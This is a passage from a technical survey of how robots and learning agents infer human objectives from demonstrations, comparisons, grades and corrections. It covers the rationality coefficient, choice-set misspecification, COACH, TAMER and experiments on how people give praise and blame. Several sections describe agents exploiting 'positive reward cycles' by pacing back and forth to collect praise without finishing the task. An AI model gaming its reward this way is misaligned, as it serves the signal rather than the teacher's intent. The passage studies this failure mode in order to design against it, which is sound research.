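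Treating the teacher's choice of signal type as evidence can also backfire. When the simulated teacher chose at random ($\beta_0 = 0$) and the robot assumed that she had a reason, it formed badly wrong beliefs and its regret rose. If she chose with even moderate care, an inaccurate estimate of $\beta_0$ did little harm. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption for teachers who seem to choose poorly. Real teachers also have reasons unrelated to the task. The rug's owner may press the red button because it is nearer than the joystick, and a robot that ignores this difference in effort will infer too much from her choice. Jeon and colleagues suggest adding effort to the model but did not include it in these simulations.

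### How reliable to assume the teacher is

Everything so far depends on $\beta$, and researchers have often set it to 1 or another convenient value for every signal. Ghosal and colleagues object that some signals are much harder to give than others. A person who fumbles with a joystick may have no trouble comparing two clips, so one value of $\beta$ can't describe her in both tasks.

Overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the rug's owner misspeaks and says that the straight route was better than the detour. The robot lowers the probability of $w = 3$ from 0.33 to 0.18 if it assumes $\beta = 0.5$, and to about 0.0025 if it assumes $\beta = 2$. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in general, a suboptimal choice makes the true reward function look exponentially less likely as the assumed $\beta$ grows. A correct answer to the same question would undo the mistake,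 but a robot that picks questions by information gain may not ask it again, because it is already almost certain.

By contrast, if the teacher never errs, the true reward function is still among those that best explain her choices, whatever value the robot assumes. An underestimate then makes the robot needlessly unsure, but doesn't lead it to the wrong objective. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise underestimating rather than overestimating.

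Their own experiments limit this advice to interpreting answers. Underestimating the teacher's reliability ($\beta$) is safe there, but it can stop the robot from asking for the teacher's best signal. In one test, the simulated teacher was very unreliable at demonstrations ($\beta = 0.1$) and very reliable at comparisons ($\beta = 10$), while the robot assumed 1 for both. Correcting the values greatly changed which questions the robot asked, because it had been underestimating the reliability of comparisons.

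Measuring $\beta$ would be better than assuming a value for it. Ghosal and colleagues give the teacher a known objective, such as "avoid the red cells", and find the value of $\beta$ that makes her signals most probable. In their simulations, the robot saw five signals for each of four known objectives, then five signals for an unknown one. When the teacher's signals were very noisy, fitting $\beta$ worked far better than assuming it was 1, and almost as well as knowing the true value.

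They repeated the exercise with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and also answered comparisons. Fitting $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose which signal to ask for. The sample was small, and the task was a grid world. Because the researchers made demonstrations difficult on purpose, the study shows that a difference in reliability matters when it exists, but not how large that difference usually is. Calibration also requires the teacher to temporarily adopt someone else's objective, which is easy when the objective concerns coloured cells and much harder when it concerns her feelings about her rug.

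### What else she could have chosen

In a comparison, the designer knows which options the teacher chose between because both are on the screen, but for demonstrations, corrections and grades, the designer has to guess what the teacher could have done and which options she considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the problem with a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper, plain packet beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

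Similarly, the teacher who has never thought of the edge demonstrates the detour because it is the better of the two routes she knows. The robot considers all three routes, so it infers that $w$ is above 4.

Freedman and colleagues simulated teachers who gave the best demonstration in their choice set, while the robot assumed a different set. They measured the return it lost compared with a robot that knew the right set:

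| Robot's assumed set | Best option available to the teacher | Best option not available to her |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | 0.04 | (cannot occur) |
| Too large | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | 0.00 | 2.06 |

In the middle column, the errors roughly cancel. Freedman and colleagues prove that they must cancel if the teacher would give the same demonstration from her real set of options as from the set the robot assumes, and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped, because a swap turns every loss into an equal gain. The average loss is highest when the robot's set leaves out some of her real options. Her demonstration may then be the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, her only options were bad paths through lava, and she picked the slightly less bad one. The robot compared it with shorter paths that touched less lava and inferred that she wanted long paths with a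 lot of lava. Cases like this were rare, and the median loss was zero in every class, but a few were severe enough to dominate the average.

Given these results, Freedman and colleagues recommend assuming a large choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming a small one. In their example, someone uses a joystick to show an assistive robot how to carry coffee upright, but she can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of the cup. If the robot assumes that she could have shown any path, it concludes that she likes spilling coffee. The robot can instead tell that she was trying to keep the cup upright if it compares her demonstration only with similar or simpler ones, most of which spill more.

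Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a teacher who always picks her best option, a robot that overestimates her choice set can become certain of the wrong reward function. A robot that underestimates it at worst learns nothing, because if the set contains only her demonstration, that demonstration fits every objective. They also show that the robot can't rely on her to display all her options, since she is trying to show what she wants. If she can either tilt the cup or flip it over and has $\beta = 5$, there is at most a 29% chance that she flips it even once in 50 demonstrations. Their robot therefore generates the alternatives itself, for instance by adding noise to her path. In their user study, it inferred people's objectives better than earlier methods did.

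The two recommendations concern different teachers, so they conflict less than they seem to. A large set is fairly harmless if the teacher can give the best demonstration and has thought of it. Jonnavittula and Losey consider people who can't give that demonstration, and for such people Freedman and colleagues also found a loss from sets that were too large. For the rug's owner, the smaller set is probably better. A robot that compares her detour only with the straight route correctly concludes that $w$ is above 2, and it can then ask her about the edge.

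### People who err in a pattern

A noisy teacher errs at random, but people also err systematically, for example by ignoring distant consequences. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know which bias a simulated person has with robots that assume random noise and a $\beta$ of 10. The wrong assumption harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see the larger one further off. A robot that assumes random noise concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that a lower $\beta$ might have reduced the harm. When they fitted $\beta$ to simulated people with several biases, this helped with short-sightedness and a tendency to fixate on extreme moments, but not with over-optimism. A robot that knew the exact bias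 often did much better.

Since nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, it matters whether a slightly wrong one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in any task with continuous actions, and for any set of demonstrations, there could be a teacher who differs from the robot's model by as little as you like and still leads it to a hugely wrong reward function. They construct this teacher by changing only how likely she is to take the exact actions in the data. Real people are unlikely to differ from the model in such a targeted way.

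The encouraging result excludes such teachers by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters $\theta$. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never turns her towards vanilla. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

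The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred parameters. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model $\tilde\pi$ is from the teacher's real behaviour $\pi^*$, averaged over the states she visits, and $c$ measures the strength of the concavity. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the error. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did little harm in grid worlds and in a lunar landing game, including with data from real people. They also give a simple navigation task that violates the concavity assumption. They assume that perfect data would identify the reward function, but whether it would is a separate problem.

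Using several signals might protect the agent when its model of one of them is wrong. Summing over all reward functions is rarely possible, and *Reward-rational choice* left open how to do the calculation at scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trained a separate reward model for each of six simulated signals and combined them afterwards. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) fitted one neural network to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. The network outputs a probability distribution over the reward for each state and action.

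Their method keeps the single hidden reward function but allows different formulas for different signals. For ratings, it assumes that the teacher has a series of thresholds and gives "two out of ten" when her impression of the trip falls between the first and the second. The thresholds can be unevenly spaced, and the system can learn them. For stops, it assumes that she becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes add up. Someone who doubts that a grade is a noisy choice between two trajectories can therefore change how the model treats grades and keep the rest.

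Baur and colleagues then made the simulated teacher less reliable than the model assumed, one signal at a time. With faulty comparisons, ratings or stops, the combined learner kept at least 90% of its performance in the two grid worlds they report in most detail. Learners that relied on the faulty signal alone did much worse. But faulty demonstrations cut the combined learner to between 38% and 50% of its normal performance, about as low as when all four signals were faulty at once.

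Combining signals can correct for a bad one, unless the bad one is a demonstration that the model treats as more reliable than it is. All of this feedback was simulated, though, and in the tests with one faulty signal, the others had exactly the reliability set in the model. A teacher who has never thought of the edge will leave it out of her demonstrations. She may also praise the detour and never stop the robot for taking it, in which case all her signals would mislead the robot in the same direction.

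## What people mean by praise and blame

To combine a grade with other signals, an agent needs an interpretation of what the grade means. Jeon and colleagues took "bad" to mean "worse than I expected". TAMER treats grades as numbers to predict, and policy shaping treats them as votes. These are all guesses about what people mean, and researchers have checked some of them by having people train an agent and recording the grades they gave.

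### Reward, verdict or advantage

Suppose the robot has always gone straight across the rug, and today it takes the detour. Whether the teacher should praise it depends on what she uses grades for.

If a grade is a **reward**, the teacher grades each step by its immediate reward, such as −1 for a step onto bare floor, and the robot adds up the grades. If a grade is a **verdict**, the teacher is telling the robot whether it did the right thing. The right route is the edge, so the detour gets blame, whatever the robot did on earlier trips. If a grade is an **advantage**, the teacher is telling the robot whether it did better or worse than it usually does. The detour is worth 3 more than going straight, so it gets praise now, but it will get blame once the robot has learned to take the edge.

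Zhang and colleagues' survey sorts algorithms by these readings and puts TAMER under reward, though it fits awkwardly there. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that a TAMER agent maximises only the next grade, so each grade works more like an action value under the best possible policy, which doesn't depend on how the agent currently behaves.

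### Pacing back and forth for praise

Interpreting praise and blame as reward is convenient because any standard reinforcement learning algorithm could then learn from a person without modification. This approach has had some success. MacGlashan and colleagues mention a prosthetic arm and a program that learned from its users in an online chat room. But praise that seems sensible can teach such an agent the wrong behavior.

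Suppose the agent is three steps from its goal, and the episode ends when it gets there. The teacher gives +1 for every step forward and −0.5 for every step back. If the agent walks straight to the goal, it earns 3. If it paces back and forth for 20 steps, it earns $10 \times 1 - 10 \times 0.5 = 5$, and it can keep pacing to earn more. Researchers call a loop that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain a positive reward cycle.

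Discounting stops the agent from pacing forever only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is low enough. With $\gamma = 0.9$, pacing forever is worth $(1 - 0.5\gamma)/(1 - \gamma^2) \approx 2.9$, and going straight to the goal is worth about 2.7. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the values are about 1.7 and 2.4, so the agent goes to the goal. A TAMER agent, which considers only the next grade, always prefers the step forward.

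The teacher could also break the cycle herself, by penalizing a step back more than she rewards a step forward, or by giving praise only when the learner reaches the goal. If people did either without being told, it would be safe to treat their feedback as reward.

Early studies suggested that people's praise and blame don't work well as reward for standard learning algorithms. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) let untrained people control a simulated robot's reward signal to see whether such rewards suit a standard algorithm. In a companion paper that year, Thomaz and Breazeal reported evidence that people gave guidance as well as feedback. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, Knox found in 2012 that agents which treated people's grades as reward often fell into positive reward cycles. Knox and Stone later built a version of TAMER that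 planned further ahead, but it needed a model of the environment and had to treat the ends of episodes specially.

### Incentives or communication

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used these cycles to test whether people treat grades as incentives or as a way to communicate which actions are right. People who treat grades as incentives should avoid creating a cycle, or remove it once the learner exploits it, while those who use grades to communicate have no reason to care about cycles.

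Participants trained virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each dog had to walk from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right by going up the left side and across the top, without entering the four garden tiles. Participants graded each step on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing and praise (0.5) to treats (1).

In the first experiment, 39 people graded single steps by 24 different dogs, which together covered every possible move. They also said which mixtures of rewards and punishments a dog would find worthwhile. By their own judgements, 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive reward cycle. One loop took the dog up the path, down through the garden and back to the start, and earned an average of 1.20, more than the largest treat.

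Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people to test whether people regard a biscuit as an incentive and "Good dog!" as a message. Half could give only physical rewards and punishments, and half could use only words. The results were almost the same, with 36 of 40 people creating a cycle with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one.

Not everyone, however, graded whether each action was correct. Fifteen of the original 39 people did, praising correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another sixteen mostly graded the tile the dog stepped onto, praising any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the rest. An agent that treated their praise as a judgement of each action would learn that walking backwards was correct.

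In other experiments, people trained a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever grades they gave. When the dog walked the loop through the garden after two days of perfect behaviour, people's grades for the loop added up to 0.67 on average. When it walked the loop after seven perfect days instead, the total was 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. This weakens the evidence from that loop. But people still gave about 0.43 for the early steps of the correct route, so other loops with a positive total may have remained.

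Those grades fell only part of the way to zero. If they were fixed verdicts, they should have stayed the same, and if they were advantages, they should have fallen to about zero once the dog was perfect. People may have been mixing the two, or getting bored.

The strongest test used agents that really learned from the grades. In each of three experiments, 180 people trained either an agent that collected reward or one that inferred which actions the teacher considered right. The second kind works backwards from the grades by Bayes' rule:

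$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a policy the teacher might have in mind, and $f_i$ is her grade for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. A policy gains probability if it would make her grades likely.

People taught both kinds of agent to stay on the path, but they were much better at teaching the signal-reading agents to enter the house. The reward-collecting agents tended to stay on the path, where they were praised. Their teachers did not cut back the praise in response, although they had been promised a bonus that depended on the dog's performance. In the first of these experiments, teachers gave slightly more praise to the agents that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

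All of the agents learned the task from a simulated teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path, so the task was not too hard for them. The people could have given the same rewards and punishments, but they didn't. The results were similar when the agents never acted at random, and when the pictures showed children instead of dogs. The participants worked online with a tiny grid and about ten training days, so people who work with a robot for weeks might learn to adapt. But the results are strong evidence that a designer shouldn't expect newcomers to produce a safe reward function by grading.

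People who are punished also seem to treat punishment as a message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates clearly to work as well as a harmful one.

### Praise that turns into blame

If grades communicate something, they might still communicate either a verdict or an advantage. The difference shows up in mediocre actions. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 8 and 2, and subtract the state value, the average value of what the agent usually does:

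| What the agent usually does | State value | Advantage of best action (10) | Advantage of middle action (8) | Advantage of worst action (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst action | 2 | +8 | +6 | 0 |
| Each action equally often | 6.67 | +3.33 | +1.33 | −4.67 |
| The best action 90% of the time, the others 5% each | 9.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −7.5 |

The middle action goes from strong praise to mild praise to blame, though its value is always 8. If the verdict were fixed, it would get blame in every row. The best action gets less praise as it becomes routine.

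MacGlashan and colleagues note that professional animal trainers deliberately grade in this way. They praise a good action less as the animal adopts it, vary the strength of a grade with the size of the improvement, and reward a clumsy approximation until the animal can do better. The last technique is called policy shaping, but it is unrelated to the vote-counting algorithm of the same name. Rewarding approximations gives the learner a direction even when it is still far from being able to perform the best action.

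Earlier studies had found that teachers give less feedback as training goes on, but tiredness could explain that. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether the same step could get praise from some people and blame from others. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles, an "alright" dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told participants how good their dog already was and showed them examples of all three behaviours.

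Each person then graded three walks on a scale from −50 to 50. The third walk was always the "alright" one, and the experimenters compared the grades for its first step:

| Condition | First two walks | Third walk | Mean grade | Median grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | bad | alright | +9.8 | +24 |
| Steady | alright | alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Getting worse | good | alright | −10.8 | −18 |

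People praised the same step if the dog had been worse before and gave blame otherwise. This contradicts the assumption, made by methods such as TAMER and the vote-counting algorithm, that each action has a fixed grade.

The experiment's results fit the advantage reading only partly. A steady dog does what it always does, so the advantage of its step should be about zero. Yet people gave it the lowest grades, though these were not reliably lower than the grades of the dog that got worse. They may have been comparing it with the best route as well as with its past, and may also have been annoyed that it had ignored two rounds of feedback. The experiment shows convincingly that people take the agent's history into account, but not that they compute an advantage.

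### Actor-critic COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm on the advantage reading anyway. This is the actor-critic COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), not the corrective one. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse than usual each one turned out. In COACH, the teacher replaces the critic. After a grade $f$ for action $a$ in state $s$, the agent changes the parameters $\theta$ of its policy by

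$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}\, f$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s,a)$ makes the action more likely. Praise moves them in this direction, blame moves them in the opposite direction, and silence ($f = 0$) leaves them unchanged. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far they move. Dividing by $\pi_\theta(s,a)$ compensates for the agent getting more grades for actions it takes more often.

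Suppose the robot chooses each route a third of the time. It has one preference number per route and turns these numbers into probabilities with the same exponential formula as in the choice model. It takes the detour and hears "good" ($f = 1$). With $\alpha = 0.3$, its preference for the detour rises by 0.2 and the other two fall by 0.1 each, so the probability of the detour goes from 0.33 to 0.40. If the teacher blames the detour later, after the robot has found the edge, the probability goes back down. The robot stores no value for the detour that would conflict with her new grade.

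If the grades equal the advantages, the average update points in the direction that increases the expected return fastest, and the algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. Action values under the current policy give the same average update, because they differ from the advantages only by $V_\pi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Adding the same amount to every action's grade has no effect on average because the action probabilities always add up to 1.

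The teacher can't see the agent's policy, so she has to estimate its habits by watching. Ho and colleagues have some evidence that people can do this. Their participants' ratings of a dog's ability correlated with its true ability at 0.95 on average. Ratings of its day-to-day improvement were much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44.

For robots that act many times a second, MacGlashan and colleagues had the agent assign each grade to a moment slightly in the past, to allow for the teacher's reaction time. The agent also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of its recent actions, so that a grade changes the probabilities of all of them. They tested this on a small wheeled robot that had a camera and chose an action every 33 milliseconds. For grades of +1 and −1, the weight on past actions halved in under half a second. A +4 grade used a trace that took nearly four minutes to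 halve, so the teacher could reward a whole sequence at once.

The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, such as following a ball and going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. TAMER learned the three simple ones but neither of the two that combined earlier lessons. It failed at going back and forth because it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. In the other task, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole approach. TAMER couldn't learn from this because it can't reinforce a long series of past actions. In a case constructed to show why TAMER forgets, MacGlashan and colleagues used a burst of rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still,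 but after they gave it one small reward, it drove forward.

Suppose a TAMER agent predicts a grade of 4 for staying and 3 for moving. If the teacher grades staying +1 and the prediction moves halfway toward that grade, it falls to 2.5, below the 3 predicted for moving. A teacher who praises less as the agent improves could therefore make it unlearn what she is praising. In COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. The demonstration is persuasive evidence for this mechanism, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so it shows little about how an ordinary owner would fare.

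*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks.

### When the reading is wrong

MacGlashan and colleagues also ran each algorithm with grades it was not designed for. A simulated agent had to walk around a row of forbidden cells to a goal. Its simulated teacher gave the task's own rewards, a fixed grade for each action, or the advantage:

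| Grades given | Q-learning (collects reward) | TAMER | Actor-critic COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | learned well | could fail | poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
| Fixed grade per action | failed because of reward cycles | best | nearly as good |
| Advantage | slow, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | best |

COACH was the most robust of the three, but it needed the trace to cope with rewards that arrive only at the goal.

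Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked whether one algorithm could be guaranteed to work under all three readings. They found that the original COACH wrongly ignores the discount factor, behaving as if the distant future mattered as much as the present. In their example, going left is worth $4 + 10\gamma$ and going right is worth 10, so left is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.5$, left is worth 9, but the agent still chooses it. The original algorithm can therefore settle on a worse policy if the grades are rewards or verdicts, but Shah and colleagues expect it to converge properly if the grades are advantages.

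Their variant, episodic COACH, counts the steps $t$ since the episode began and makes two changes:

$$e \leftarrow e + g_t, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \gamma^{t} f_t\, e$$

Here $g_t$ is the fraction from the original COACH update, calculated for the action at step $t$, and $f_t$ is the grade for that action. The trace $e$ no longer fades, so each grade affects all earlier actions in the episode equally. The factor $\gamma^t$ makes later grades count for less.

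- With **rewards**, each action collects credit for its own grade and all the discounted grades that follow. On average this is its action value, so the update has the right direction.
- With **verdicts** of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a policy that is always right earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, and every mistake removes a term. The policy that collects the most is therefore the one the teacher wants.
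- With **advantages**, the later grades average out to zero, because an agent that follows its usual policy is on average no better than usual. Only the grade for the action itself remains.

In all three cases, the algorithm converges to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the slope is flat but the policy may not be the best. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, it did well with each kind of grade.

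The proof assumes that the teacher picks one interpretation of praise and blame, keeps to it throughout, and grades every action exactly as it requires. The agent doesn't need to know which interpretation she picked, which is a real advance, but the people in Ho and colleagues' experiments would not have given such consistent feedback.

The argument for verdicts also assumes that the grades continue forever. If they stop when the episode ends at the goal, an agent three steps away collects only 3 by finishing, but 10 by pacing back and forth for 20 steps. This is the same cycle as before, and it is how Q-learning failed in MacGlashan and colleagues' test. The designer would have to keep rewarding the agent after it arrives, or make the negative grades for wrong actions outweigh the praise for right ones.

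Even perfect advantages don't help an agent that misreads them. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) simulated teachers for an agent that had to reach a goal without entering prohibited rooms. The agent treated each grade as a judgement of the immediate consequences of its last action. When the grades were advantages based on long-term consequences, far-sighted agents reached the goal but broke many rules, and short-sighted agents kept the rules but rarely reached it. Grades that compared the last action with ideal behaviour, regardless of the agent's habits, worked much better. A mixture of 70% action advice and 30% such grades gave the best compromise. The advantage therefore isn't automatically a better signal to learn from, though it may be a better description of how people give feedback.

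### Learning the teacher's habits

Since people grade differently, the agent could try to work out how its own teacher does it. Loftin and colleagues did this in SABL, which MacGlashan and colleagues describe as a relative of policy shaping. SABL treats grades as evidence about the policy the teacher wants. It also has adjustable parameters for how often she gives explicit praise and explicit blame, which let the agent learn from her silence.

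Suppose two teachers never praise a wrong action or scold a right one. The first scolds 90% of wrong actions but praises only 20% of right ones. She is silent after 80% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones, so her silence multiplies the odds that the action was right by 8. The second praises 90% of right actions but scolds only 20% of wrong ones, so her silence divides those odds by 8. Cederborg and colleagues' rule of treating silence as approval would suit the first teacher but badly mislead an agent learning from the second. TAMER's rule of ignoring silence is correct only for a teacher who is silent equally often after right and wrong actions.

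The agent can learn these percentages from a calibration task where the right action is already known, as Ghosal and colleagues did for the rationality coefficient. It can also estimate the teacher's habits and intentions together, but this is riskier because a long run of silence could come from a strict teacher with a good agent or a generous teacher with a bad one.

Zhang and colleagues recommend inferring the type of feedback and adapting to it during training, or designing methods that work with every type. They also point out that instructions change how people grade. Telling the teacher how her grades will affect the agent takes little effort and is worth trying, though Ho and colleagues' participants kept praising the same steps while the agent visibly exploited this.

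SABL still assumes that the teacher's habits don't depend on how well the agent is doing. Suppose the generous teacher stops praising the edge because the robot now takes it every time. Her silence means that nothing needs to change, and COACH treats it that way. But an agent that has learned that she praises 90% of right actions would count each silent trip as evidence that the edge was wrong.

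## What people mean by a correction or a preference

A correction can be ambiguous, though it seems easier to interpret than praise or silence because it shows a particular behavior. If the teacher pushes the robot off the straight route and onto the edge of the rug, the robot can detect the new path but can't tell whether it is the best route she can think of, the best she could get with a small push, or just one she finds acceptable.

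### Best, nearby or merely better

Researchers have built methods on each of these readings. DAgger trains the agent to copy the teacher's action as if it were the best possible one. Losey and colleagues assume that the teacher chooses the push that best balances the return of the new path against the effort of pushing. Shivaswamy and Joachims assume only that her result closes some share of the gap between the agent's proposal and the best result.

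Despite this disagreement, the rule for learning from pushes and the coactive rule are the same apart from the step size. Both move the weights by the difference in features between her path and the robot's, so the robot ends up with the same weights whatever she meant. The justifications differ. Losey and colleagues derive the rule from their model of effort, as an approximate best estimate of her objective. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the system's proposals get closer to the best ones on average, provided she keeps improving them, and they make no claim about why she chose her result.

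The difference matters once the robot draws a firmer conclusion than "move the weights this way". Suppose the teacher never errs, and that pushing the robot onto the edge costs her effort worth 1, while pushing it all the way onto the detour costs 3. She pushes it onto the edge:

| What the robot takes her push to mean | What it can conclude about $w$ |
|---|---|
| The edge is the best route | $1 < w < 4$ |
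| The edge is the best route for the effort | $1.5 < w < 6$ |
| The edge is better than going straight | $w > 1$ |

A teacher with $w = 5$ values the detour at −10 and the edge at −11, so she would prefer the detour. But after subtracting the effort, she gets −13 from the detour and −12 from the edge, so she settles for the edge. A robot that assumes the edge is her ideal rules out the true value of $w$.

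With a step size of 1, the feature-difference rule only moves the robot's estimate from 0 to 2. Later pushes can raise it, but she may never make them, because the robot now takes the edge by itself and pushing it onto the detour would gain her 1, which may not be worth the effort. If she doesn't push, a robot that treats the edge as her ideal has no reason to ask about anything else.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes some intermediate positions. Mehta and Losey assume that the corrected stretch is better than slight variations of it. Bobu and colleagues have the robot trust a correction less if none of its candidate objectives can explain the correction. That would help with the sleeping cat, for which the robot has no feature.

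Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, argue for the weakest reading, that a correction may be only an acceptable recovery from wherever the robot had reached. Their experiments show that a robot can learn a good deal on this assumption, but they don't show that people mean nothing more. Their data come from a task in which people guided blocks into holes, and Wang and colleagues report that people usually let go of the arm very close to the right hole. When a block either fits or doesn't, the acceptable place to put it and the best place are nearly the same. The readings would differ much more in the rug example, where three routes all get the cup to the table.

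### Why she stepped in when she did

The timing of a correction can also be informative. Suppose the teacher keeps quiet while the robot crosses the floor, then grabs it as a wheel touches the rug. This suggests that she was happy with the robot on the floor but not on the rug. Spencer and colleagues (2022) built a method on this idea. As Wang and colleagues describe it, her intervention marks the boundary between actions she finds acceptable and those she doesn't. When she doesn't intervene, that suggests that what the robot is doing is good enough. On this reading, the robot could learn to stay off the rug as well as how to leave it.

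But people also keep quiet for other reasons. In the study that supplied the data for both 2026 papers, 120 people each supervised a robot arm for an hour while it tried to put 64 blocks into holes of matching shape and colour. They could take hold of the arm at any time. The researchers told them that the arm was learning from them and that successful trials would earn them a bonus. In fact, the arm followed planned movements, some of which ended slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour. The study recorded 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections.

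People often waited until the movement was nearly over before correcting the robot. Their silence until then probably didn't mean approval, since the arm was heading for the wrong hole. They may have been unsure where it was going, or curious whether it would turn. They also tended to step in earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. So the timing of a correction, like a grade, depends partly on what the teacher thinks of the robot.

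Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether and when someone would intervene. It used seven features of the movement, including whether the arm was heading straight for the goal, how steadily it moved and how easily an onlooker could guess where it was going. The usual choice model would use only one of these, the efficiency of the path. The network with all seven predicted interventions better, which suggests that people react to more than lost efficiency. Surprisingly, when the data left out the latest corrections, removing the distance to the goal from the features improved the predictions further.

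They then asked whether timing helps a robot guess the goal of a correction that has only just begun. Using timing along with the place where the person grabbed the arm and the direction of the first movement improved the guesses, but only for corrections in the first 90% of the planned movement. When later corrections were included, adding timing made the guesses worse. Once the person had let go, timing added nothing, because the arm's position already revealed the goal.

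### A steady decline, or a peak and a drop

Wang and Fitzgerald wanted to use the timing of corrections for more than a single division of the behaviour. They took 876 corrections made within the first 90% of the planned movement and turned the behaviour before and after each one into preference pairs.

For the behaviour before the intervention, they considered two hypotheses. The first is a **steady decline**: people monitor the robot continuously, its behaviour looks worse and worse to them, and they step in when the deviations have added up. If $V(x_t)$ is the value that the teacher sees in the robot's situation at time $t$, and she intervenes at time $t_c$, then

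$$V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1}) \quad \text{for every } t < t_c$$

The other hypothesis is a **peak and a drop**. The robot seems to make progress up to some moment $t_p$, and only then do things go downhill:

$$V(x_{t+1}) > V(x_t) \ \text{ for } t < t_p, \qquad V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1}) \ \text{ for } t_p \le t < t_c$$

Nobody observes the peak, so the method alternates between estimating its position from the current values and refitting the values to the estimated peaks. In the rug example, each of the robot's first steps across the bare floor is worse than the one before if the decline is steady, but those steps are progress if there is a peak and then a drop.

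Wang and Fitzgerald assumed that, after the intervention, the corrected path was better than the path the robot had planned. They compared the two paths either as wholes or separately at 30 matching points. They then trained a network to learn a value function that made all these preferences likely, using a formula close to Bradley-Terry.

The teacher's real values are hidden, so they tested the learned ones on two tasks. In goal inference, the robot spreads its belief over possible goals on a one-centimetre grid. The error is the divergence between that belief and a target centred on the true goal, and 0 is a perfect match. In forecasting, it predicts how many seconds remain until the person intervenes. These averages come from the stage at which they chose the models' settings:

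| Preference pairs | Goal inference error | Forecasting error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| After: corrected path better as a whole | 0.703 | 1.119 |
| After: corrected path better at each point | 0.073 | 1.182 |
| Before: steady decline, neighbouring moments | 0.159 | 0.938 |
| Before: steady decline, any two moments | 0.216 | 1.140 |
| Before: peak and drop, neighbouring moments | 0.239 | 1.109 |
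| Before: peak and drop, any two moments | 0.500 | 1.204 |

The point-by-point correction was best for inferring the goal, and the steady decline was best for forecasting. The steady decline also beat the peak and drop on both tasks when both used the same kind of pairs. Comparing neighbouring moments worked better than comparing any two. Wang and Fitzgerald take this to mean that timing is better evidence of local changes than of a ranking of everything that came before. These results are for neural networks. When the value was a weighted sum of the features, as the feature-difference rule assumes, every goal inference error was above 1.5.

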